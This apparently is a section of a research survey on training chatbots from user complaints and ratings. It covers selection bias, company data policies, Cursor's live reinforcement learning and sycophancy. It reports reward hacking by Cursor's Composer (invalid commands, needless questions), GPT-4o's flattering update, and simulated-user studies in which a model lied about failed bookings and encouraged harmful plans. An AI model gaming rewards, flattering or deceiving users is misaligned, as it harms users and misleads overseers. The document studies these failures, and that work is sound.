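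Liu and colleagues' evidence supports only the narrow claim that training a model to imitate complaint-based answers, with no filter for personal wishes and no complaint in the prompt, can make it worse at detailed requests. It doesn't show that complaints are too noisy to use. Their detector mislabeled many messages, the stronger model had to revise weak drafts, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that about half of all complaints shouldn't change the answer for other users.

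Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that an accurate complaint helps a model fix errors it would otherwise miss, and that LLM judges often overlook those fixes. They don't show that real complaints are usually accurate, or that models trained on those complaints are better than their scores suggest.

A better experiment would use one set of real requests and have one model write all the new answers. The model would revise the same drafts three times, once with the user's complaint, once with a complaint from another conversation, and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. Each set of revisions would become a separate training set. The last two are needed because a model may improve simply from being told to try again. When Kumar and colleagues told a model only to revise, the share of instructions it followed rose from 84% to 87%, and with an accurate list of its failures the share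 rose to 90%. Feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions lowered the share to 70%, which suggests how much harm a mistaken complaint could do.

The experiment should train one model on complaints that apply to everyone and another on personal ones, since the two could have opposite effects on a general benchmark. Where possible, it should measure results with checks that need no judge, such as running code or comparing a math answer with the known solution.

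Many requests have no such check, and hiring annotators is a poor substitute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revisions but gave up because the answers were long and the subjects too varied. The users who made the requests are best placed to judge, without knowing which model wrote which reply. Detecting a small effect this way takes many comparisons. If users preferred the complaint-trained model 55% of the time, an experimenter would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. In Jin and colleagues' human study, ten people each judged 50 answers, and they compared the trained models only with the untrained one.

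## Whose reactions are recorded, and what does that distort?

Even if a developer labeled every complaint in a log correctly, the labels would cover only the users who complain. Most users say nothing about an answer, good or bad, and those who react aren't a random sample. A model whose mistakes go unnoticed can therefore look better than a model that makes fewer mistakes.

### Why silence is not neutral

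In an invented example, 1,000 people use model A and another 1,000 use model B. With either model, 1% of satisfied users say thanks. Model A satisfies 800 of its users, and 20% of the other 200 complain. Model B satisfies only 700, but its errors are harder to spot, so only 5% of the other 300 complain.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied users | 800 | 700 |
| Users who say thanks | 8 | 7 |
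| Users who complain | 40 | 15 |
| Praise as a share of all reactions | 17% | 32% |
| Share of users who don't complain | 96.0% | 98.5% |

A developer who looks only at the reactions would choose model B, and so would one who counts silence as approval. Counting silence as disapproval favors model A, but only by 8 thank-yous to 7, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often users stay silent after a bad answer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it labeled 63% as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user did, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

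The 79% is a rough figure. Most of the conversations contain only one user message, so the log couldn't have recorded a reaction. In conversations with more than one, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Both figures also depend on language models' judgments of what counted as a failure. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed closely (kappa 0.84) when both worked from the same summary of warning signs, but less closely (0.62) when each read the conversations directly. Still, in See and Manning's much smaller study, users also objected to few of the chatbot's faulty replies.

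Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so the test doesn't show whether users would have noticed the mistakes.

Users may stay silent because they can't tell whether an answer is right. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem verifiability and lists it as one of four barriers to good feedback. Visible failures in WildChat were most overrepresented in software development, where users can run the code and see it fail. A log of complaints is therefore likely to contain too many coding errors and too few mistakes about, for example, leases.

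### Who speaks up

Skilled chatbot users seem to complain more than novices. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the user's skill in about 27,000 conversations from the larger edition of WildChat. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. Among the least skilled, 24% contained a failure, and 12% of those were visible. The most skilled group therefore had about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations, compared with 3 for the least skilled. The skilled users also set harder tasks, which helps explain why they met more failures.

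Part of this result is true by definition. Claude judged each user's skill from the same conversation in which it looked for failures, and it counted refining the chatbot's answers as a sign of skill and passively accepting them as a sign of low skill. A user who objected to a bad answer was therefore more likely to get a high grade. The study doesn't show whether people with more experience, measured separately, complain more.

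Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023. Daily users were more likely to click the thumb buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments in the feedback form. Written feedback also varied by region. These associations were all fairly weak. Of the 78 people who had not reported using any of the feedback features, about a third said they didn't know the option existed.

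Cooper and Zafiroglu stress that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general. They recruited partly through AI forums, and more than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35. The survey covered feedback buttons and forms, so its results may not apply to complaints in ordinary messages, which users can make without a special feature.

There is even less evidence about language. Most respondents reported no barriers to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, but language was one of the most common barriers among those who reported any. Potts and Sudhof used only English conversations, so their figures don't show whether people complain as openly in other languages.

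Different ways of collecting feedback can also give opposite impressions of how satisfied users are. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The developers clicked a thumb button on only 0.6% of turns, and a language model judged about 7% of turns negative in wording and 1% positive. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the thumb ratings from Claude users in October and November 2024 were positive. The two studies cover different products and users, but Lin and colleagues found the same gap between thumb ratings and wording within Microsoft's Copilot.

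Unhappy users may also stop appearing in the log. In the Google study, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). If the same happens elsewhere, a log can become more positive over time simply because dissatisfied people have left.

A few sources can also supply a large part of a log. Potts and Sudhof estimate that more than 200,000 conversations in the larger edition of WildChat came from one chatbot persona in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. They suspect somebody was using the free service to run an online bot. These conversations made up about 6% of their sample, and another 16% used variations of a single viral template for writing image prompts. Training on the whole log would give both a great deal of weight.

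A few users can also dominate the data on a particular topic. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used classifiers to look for signs of emotional engagement among about 6,000 heavy users. Most users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. A model that learns from reactions to emotional conversations may therefore learn mostly from those few people. Some people also distort the record on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that an attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers can lastingly change how a model behaves for everyone.

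### Praise for bad answers and complaints about good ones

Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of 1,000 requests that drew praise, 1,000 that drew complaints and 1,000 random ones from each of their two logs. In both logs, the praised requests were slightly more toxic than the others. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering improper requests instead of refusing.

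Requests that drew praise had the highest average quality in WildChat but the lowest in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In WildChat, this may be because users appreciated good answers to clear, difficult questions. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised requests came from users who were trying to get a model to break its rules and used praise to encourage it. A developer who trains on praised answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M would therefore reward some of the behavior that safety training tries to prevent.

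Complaints can be just as misleading when the chatbot was right to refuse. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both logs and were about equally common whether users praised, complained or did neither, so they don't explain most complaints. Even a few can matter, though the 572 complaints about justified refusals that Peng and colleagues overruled for WildReward equal only about 0.3% of its final data.

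The smaller version of WildReward was tested with and without these corrections on two sets of safety questions. One set contains sensitive requests that should be refused, and the other contains harmless requests that should get help.

| Training data | Correct when refusal is right | Correct when helping is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

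Without the corrections, the reward model preferred an answer to a refusal almost regardless of the request. With them, it wrongly preferred a refusal in 28% of the harmless cases. Peng and colleagues describe the uncorrected version both as leaving out the corrected cases and as keeping the users' negative labels on them, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Either way, how the reward model judged refusals depended on a tiny part of the data.

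The log also omits the reactions of people outside the conversation whom a refusal protects. If a user asks for a message that would frighten a former partner and the chatbot refuses, the log may record the user's complaint, but the former partner has no way to say that the refusal was right.

### When users want different things

Even sincere, well-informed users can want opposite things. Suppose 1,000 users have the same mix of preferences as the WildChat users that Jin and colleagues studied, so 360 prefer concise answers and 500 prefer expansive ones. Suppose also that a chatbot gives them all medium-length answers. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second complain, the log will contain 36 complaints that answers are too long and 10 that they are too short. Training on these complaints would make the answers shorter, although more users wanted longer ones.

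Counting every user equally would favor the larger group, but 360 people would still get answers they didn't want. Liu and colleagues leave open whose preferences a model should follow. *ComPO* (2024) criticizes the usual approach of training a model to produce answers that people generally prefer, without regard to who expressed each preference. It instead adds information about the person or community to the model's input, an approach the researchers tested with Reddit, where each forum's readers have their own idea of a good answer.

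### Estimating what silent users thought

Search engines can correct clicks for position because they can measure how often users look at each rank. A chat developer can try something similar by giving more weight to reactions from groups that rarely react. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this in a simulation with about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, 62.5% of them good. Simulated users rated a small share of the answers, always honestly, and were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one.

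The plain average of the ratings suggested that 26% of answers were good, which is 36 points too low. Morandi and Viswanathan then weighted the ratings so that each topic counted in proportion to its real size. This raised the estimate to 38%, still 25 points too low. Weighting by topic corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but within each topic dissatisfied users are still more likely to leave a rating.

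The underlying problem is that the log contains too little information. Let $q$ be the share of satisfied users, $r_+$ the share of them who say thanks, and $r_-$ the share of the others who complain. The log gives only two numbers:

$$\text{praise rate} = q\,r_+ \qquad\qquad \text{complaint rate} = (1-q)\,r_-$$

In the example, 0.8% of model A's users say thanks and 4% complain. In fact, 80% of its users are satisfied ($q$), 1% of those say thanks ($r_+$), and 20% of the rest complain ($r_-$). But a model that satisfies only 20% of its users would produce the same log if 4% of the satisfied users said thanks and 5% of the others complained. More data from the same log can't show which set of values is correct.

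Morandi and Viswanathan got a better estimate by adding assumptions about how people respond. They assumed that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating, that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one, and that both figures vary by topic. The estimate rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations.

This test favored the method because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from between 2% and 12%, and the assumed 7% was the midpoint. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the assumptions increased the error to 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. An interval 34 points wide would also be of little use for choosing between model A and model B.

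A company's dashboard shows how many ratings arrived, but not how many satisfied and dissatisfied users could have left one. This undercuts Morandi and Viswanathan's claim that a company can get the response rates from its dashboard without independent ratings. Model A's dissatisfied users are 20 times as likely to speak as its satisfied ones, but its log has only five complaints for every thank-you.

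The rates at which users thank or complain can also change when the model does. If the developer learned model A's true rates and applied them to model B, model B's 7 thanks would stand for 700 satisfied users, but its 15 complaints for only 75 dissatisfied ones. Model B would appear to satisfy 90% of its users, when it actually satisfies 70%.

The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of users whether the answer helped. If everyone replied accurately, about 290 users per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between model A and model B. But many people would ignore the question. Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of thumb ratings to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work, and a sample of people willing to answer has its own selection bias. People who haven't noticed a mistake will also say they are satisfied.

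Developers can instead evaluate a random sample of conversations without relying on user feedback. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, used a language model to judge whether the chatbot had completed each task, because some groups of users may be more critical than others. This method includes users who give no feedback, but it replaces their opinions with an LLM's, and the LLM may miss the same errors that users do.

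Another option is to use a more common behavior. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) studied Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research. Users rated fewer than 2% of reports, so the study used clicks on links as its measure of success. The click rate was 5.5% for reports that a language model judged good and 3.8% for those it judged poor. Clicks therefore give some information about quality, but they probably also depend on much else, including the reader's curiosity.

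### Limits, filters and personalization

Limiting how many examples each user contributes would stop a few people from dominating the data. It might also improve quality, since Peng and colleagues got better reward models from data with more users. But a limit requires knowing which conversations come from the same person, and public logs include at best an IP address, which people can share or change. It also wouldn't correct for the absence of users who never react.

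A filter like the one Don-Yehiya and colleagues used in 2026 can remove complaints that apply to only one person, but it might also discard useful complaints from small groups. If a blind user complains that a table doesn't work with a screen reader, a language model might classify this as a personal preference, even though fixing the problem would help other blind users.

Personalization keeps a user's complaints but applies them only to that user, so one person's taste for short answers doesn't affect anyone else. *UPSHIFT* describes a way to do this without changing the shared model. The method uses a user's past reactions to compute a direction $v_u$, a list of numbers that represents what this user prefers. When the user sends a new request, it adds $\alpha v_u$ to the model's internal activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Methods that put a written profile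 of the user in the prompt work less well when the history contains no clear statement of what the user wants.

Personalization helps with disagreements about style, but it is less suitable for facts and refusals, where the right answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. It also does little for people who rarely react. They get the shared model, which developers may have trained on the reactions of more vocal users.

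## Do companies train on these signals now?

Some companies train on these signals, but few have described how. A company with chat logs can train on their text, measure how satisfied users were, or adjust a model to raise measured satisfaction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta state that they may train on consumer chats, and researchers at several companies have published measurements of satisfaction. The clearest public account of training a current product on live reactions comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models.

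### Permission to train

Permission to train on a chat covers different uses. If the tenant from the lease example gives permission, a developer could use the conversation as ordinary text for next-token prediction, as a sample of what people ask for, or as evidence that the bulleted list failed. Only the last use depends on the tenant's reaction, and the companies mostly don't specify in their data terms which of these they do.

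Training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn it off with the "Improve the model for everyone" setting and still keep their chat history.

In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). After October 8, 2025, existing users had to choose before they could keep using Claude. For those who agreed, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years. Users could still choose whether to allow training after Anthropic revised its privacy policy in July 2026 (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

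Google uses a single setting, Keep activity, to control both training and the saving of chats. An earlier version was on by default for adults (Google, 2025). When a user turns the setting off, future chats don't appear in their history and Gemini loses access to some connected apps (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on personal accounts | On by default | The user has to choose | On by default for adults, as of March 2025 |
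| Storage if the user allows training | Chats stay until the user deletes them | Up to five years | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that a reviewer has read |
| Storage if the user refuses | No change, but temporary chats last up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | Separate terms for work and school accounts |

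Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* reported in November 2024 that Meta could train on people's messages to its AI features, and that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would start training on European users' public posts and their conversations with the Meta AI chatbot on May 27, 2025, unless they objected through a form. Private WhatsApp conversations were exempt. Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) describes another use, under a change to Facebook's privacy policy that covers users' prompts, the answers they receive and the feedback they give to the AI.

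By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or from its API, which other companies use to build products. People who use a chatbot through their employer are therefore mostly missing from the training data, although their complaints may be among the best informed. API customers can choose to share their traffic and feedback, which OpenAI uses to measure model quality and guide training, but those who do may not be representative of all API customers.

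### Ratings, consent and deletion

Clicking a thumb button can let a company train on a conversation even if the user has opted out of training. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user sends Google feedback with the Keep activity setting off, Google also collects the user's last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' data by default but makes an exception when a user clicks a thumb button, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. The owner of an organization's account can disable the buttons.

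If the tenant opts out and then clicks thumbs-down under the bulleted list, the company may train on the whole conversation, including the lease, although the tenant probably meant only to comment on one answer. Typing "I said one paragraph" instead would leave the opt-out in place. Users who haven't opted out are less likely to realize they are giving feedback when they type a complaint than when they click a rating button, because someone who complains in a message is usually just trying to get a better answer.

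Opting out also has exceptions. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its program for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the user has turned training off. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, according to the consumer version of its help page *Is my data used for model training?* Google's settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

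Training on chats can be lawful without consent. Under EU and UK data protection law, the "legitimate interests" ground lets a company process personal data without asking first, though people may have a right to object. Google cites this ground for improving its models with people's chats, but relies on consent for using audio and recordings from Gemini Live, its voice mode.

De-identification can leave personal details in a chat. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company removes the link between a chat and the user's ID, such as an email address, before using the chat, and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Removing the tenant's email address doesn't remove the names, address and rent in the lease. Protecting those depends on the filter, and Anthropic doesn't state how often it misses something. The lease also includes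 details about the landlord, who never agreed to this use of the chat.

Two remedies from the last section, personalization and limiting how much each person contributes, are also harder without a link to the user. Anthropic states that it doesn't combine feedback with the user's other conversations. This helps privacy but rules out comparing a complaint with how that person normally writes.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. If the user later deletes their activity, Google still keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, because they are no longer connected to the account.

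According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a user deletes a chat, the company removes it from its storage within 30 days and leaves it out of future training, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in finished models. Anthropic also says that people's rights over training data are limited and that the process for acting on requests is complex.

Removing a conversation from a finished model is a technical problem as well as a policy choice. Each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights, and later examples change them again, so the model has no separate record of the tenant's lease to erase. The most reliable remedy, retraining without the conversation, is very expensive. Reactions are also hard to remove because their influence can be indirect. If "I said one paragraph" helped to train a reward model, and that reward model then scored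 millions of other answers, the complaint has influenced a chatbot that never trained on the tenant's conversation directly.

### From measuring to training

Researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have measured users' reactions in ordinary messages, but the studies described earlier don't show that the scores were later used to train a model.

A company could use a frustration detector to spot a faulty release, choose conversations for engineers to read, transfer the user to a person, or lower the reward for an answer during training. The presence of a detector in a product therefore doesn't show whether the company trains on its output. Anthropic says it may use thumb ratings to "study user behavior" and to train its models. Its help pages on training cover Claude Code, its coding assistant, but don't mention detecting frustration in what people type.

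Google says human reviewers read some Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who read the lease conversation would see the tenant's complaint and could write the paragraph the tenant wanted. But the training signal would then be the reviewer's judgment, and the complaint would matter only as far as it influenced that judgment.

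OpenAI has acknowledged using thumb ratings as a reward in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, but those are explicit feedback. No large AI lab appears to have published whether complaints in ordinary text affect its reward, or how much. Companies rarely publish their reward functions, so the lack of a statement is weak evidence either way.

### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor many of these decisions to learn from. Cursor wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions because they distract programmers (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate filter to hide low-scoring suggestions, but Cursor trained the Tab model itself to avoid making unwanted ones.

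In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's average reward only if the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. At 40%, the average reward is 0.15. At 10%, it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

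To raise the average reward $J$, Cursor uses a policy gradient method:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model does, $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ does it, and $R$ is the reward. Each update makes an action more probable if its reward was positive and less probable if it was negative. The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the model being trained. Once Cursor updates the weights, the logged suggestions come from an older version, so the company has to release the new version and collect new reactions from users. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

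The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit was fewer interruptions, which is what Cursor wanted. An accepted suggestion may still contain a bug that the programmer overlooked.

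### Live training of a coding agent

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor gives users a version of the model, converts their interactions (billions of tokens per cycle) into rewards, updates the weights, and runs automatic tests before releasing the new version. The team chose live data because realistic simulated users are much harder to build than simulated computers. The rewards are noisy, so the team needs large batches to make progress.

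Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margin of error. They also don't explain how Cursor recognizes a dissatisfied message, or whether such messages affect the reward as well as the evaluation. Some users may have complained less because Composer was faster.

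Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as the one for reading files. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward. Discarding an example has the same effect on a policy gradient as giving it a reward of 0. If real attempts at hard tasks often earned less than 0, training would make them less likely and invalid commands relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

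The other hack was harder to recognize because it resembled good behavior. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward gave it no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

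Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users object when a model doesn't do the work. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. In both of their examples, the reward didn't capture this well enough. Users may well have been annoyed by the broken commands and needless questions, but their annoyance didn't affect the reward enough to stop Composer from producing them, and the team had to step in.

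## Does training on satisfaction teach a model to appease?

Cursor's coding agent found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. A chatbot trained on user satisfaction can also do this by pleasing its users. Whether it learns to appease them depends on how often pleasing answers get a better reaction than useful ones.

### When the pleasing answer wins

Training on user reactions makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that get good reactions. Useful answers get better reactions, but so can answers that agree with users, flatter them or hide errors. Users will usually object to a false answer if they can check it, but if they can't, they may just prefer the answer they hoped for.

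In an invented example, a tenant whose lease requires three months' notice asks a chatbot, "I can leave with one month's notice, right?" The chatbot can correct the tenant or agree. The table shows the share of tenants who would approve of each answer.

| | "No, three months" | "Yes, one month" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants who check the lease | 90% | 10% |
| Tenants who don't check | 60% | 85% |
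| Average if 10% check | 63% | 77.5% |
| Average if 50% check | 75% | 47.5% |

The false answer gets more approval whenever fewer than about 24% of tenants check the lease. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what training does with such a gap. In the idealized version of RLHF that they study, the trained model gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

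where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward and $k$ is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose the original model agrees with the tenant 20% of the time, the reward is the approval rate and $k$ is 20. If 10% of tenants check, the trained model agrees 82% of the time. If half of them check, it agrees about 0.1% of the time. The same training can therefore almost eliminate the false answer or make it the usual one.

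The result also depends on how often the original model agreed with the false claim. If it had done so only once in 1,000 answers, the same training would raise the rate to just under 2%. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the original model answers from its knowledge regardless of the user's view.

They also show how the bias can enter a reward model that learns from preference pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the bias depends only on pairs where one answer agrees and the other corrects, and specifically on the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing one. A few mistakes that nearly everyone recognizes can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the remaining tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60,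 or about −0.09, so the reward favors correction even though people choose agreement in most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, had a language model write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored all the answers with the reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, appeasement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The reward models had learned from preference data, not follow-up messages, so the percentages may not apply to reward models trained on chat logs.

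Chat logs may make the problem worse. A rater who shares the mistaken belief in a request is likely to prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this bias is strongest when the same person writes the request and judges the answers. With implicit feedback, the user always does both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

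OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model handled memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially concluded that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting appeasement.

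The model did well in automated evaluations before its release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for appeasement. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to win approval should do well on all three.

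OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its accounts include no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. OpenAI also reports that users' stored memories sometimes made appeasement worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did.

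The lesson from thumbs also applies to typed reactions if a developer scores them by how pleased the user seems. "Perfect, thank you!" after the false answer about the notice period would earn the same reward as a thumbs-up. But Copilot users gave more of their praise through buttons and more of their complaints in words, so a reward based on text would depend more on avoiding complaints. Such a reward would probably encourage flattery less, but it could encourage a model to hide bad news or give in when users object.

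### How people rate answers that flatter them

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) was an early test of whether human preferences reward appeasement. It analyzed a dataset collected by Anthropic in which people chose between two answers, using statistical models to predict their choices from features of the answers. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

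Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how appeasement affects the people who receive it. They first gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every post they used, but on average the models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

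In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute and then either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering version of a chatbot or one that didn't simply take their side. The table shows how the flattered group's average ratings differed from the other group's.

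| Rating | Reading about a dispute | Discussing one's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The flattered participants also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a later version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. A single conversation still reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

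A 9% difference in ratings is small, but training can magnify a small difference if it is consistent, as in the example of the notice period. Users also can't easily check an answer about a conflict with a friend, because they know only their own side of it. The experiments did not train any models, so they show the incentive but not its effect on a model.

Real ratings follow a similar pattern in some sensitive conversations. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, the chatbot endorsed a user's theory that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send unchanged. Conversations with each of the three types of potential distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

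The pattern partly reversed when the conversation showed that harm had already happened. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values, and many of them expressed regret, such as by saying "it wasn't me" after sending messages Claude had drafted. Approval stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs, while most of those users expressed no regret. People can rate a harmful answer badly once they recognize the harm, but false beliefs tend to keep them from recognizing it.

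These are correlations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

### Training on users who are easy to fool

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on simulated users' reactions. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, another language model rated each conversation as the user would, and the researchers trained the chatbot with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

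One of the four settings was a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. The users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the other settings, it learned to endorse extreme political views, play down the risks of harmful choices, and encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs.

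Few real users would reward all of this, so in the drug-abuse setting, which resembled therapy, the researchers made only some users easy to manipulate. These users praised the chatbot for supporting harmful plans, and the others praised it for good advice. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and support their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behavior would barely change an average over all users.

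The standard tests for appeasement and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The researchers also tried using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead discourage users from traveling, which is harder for a filter to recognize as harmful.

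These results show only a limited amount about ordinary products because the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the rules that rewarded dishonesty, and they describe one of the settings as unrealistic. Real users might find out about a failed booking before rating the chatbot, and companies normally train on other rewards as well. The study does show that a model can find these strategies within a few rounds of training, and that it can learn them even when very few users reward them.

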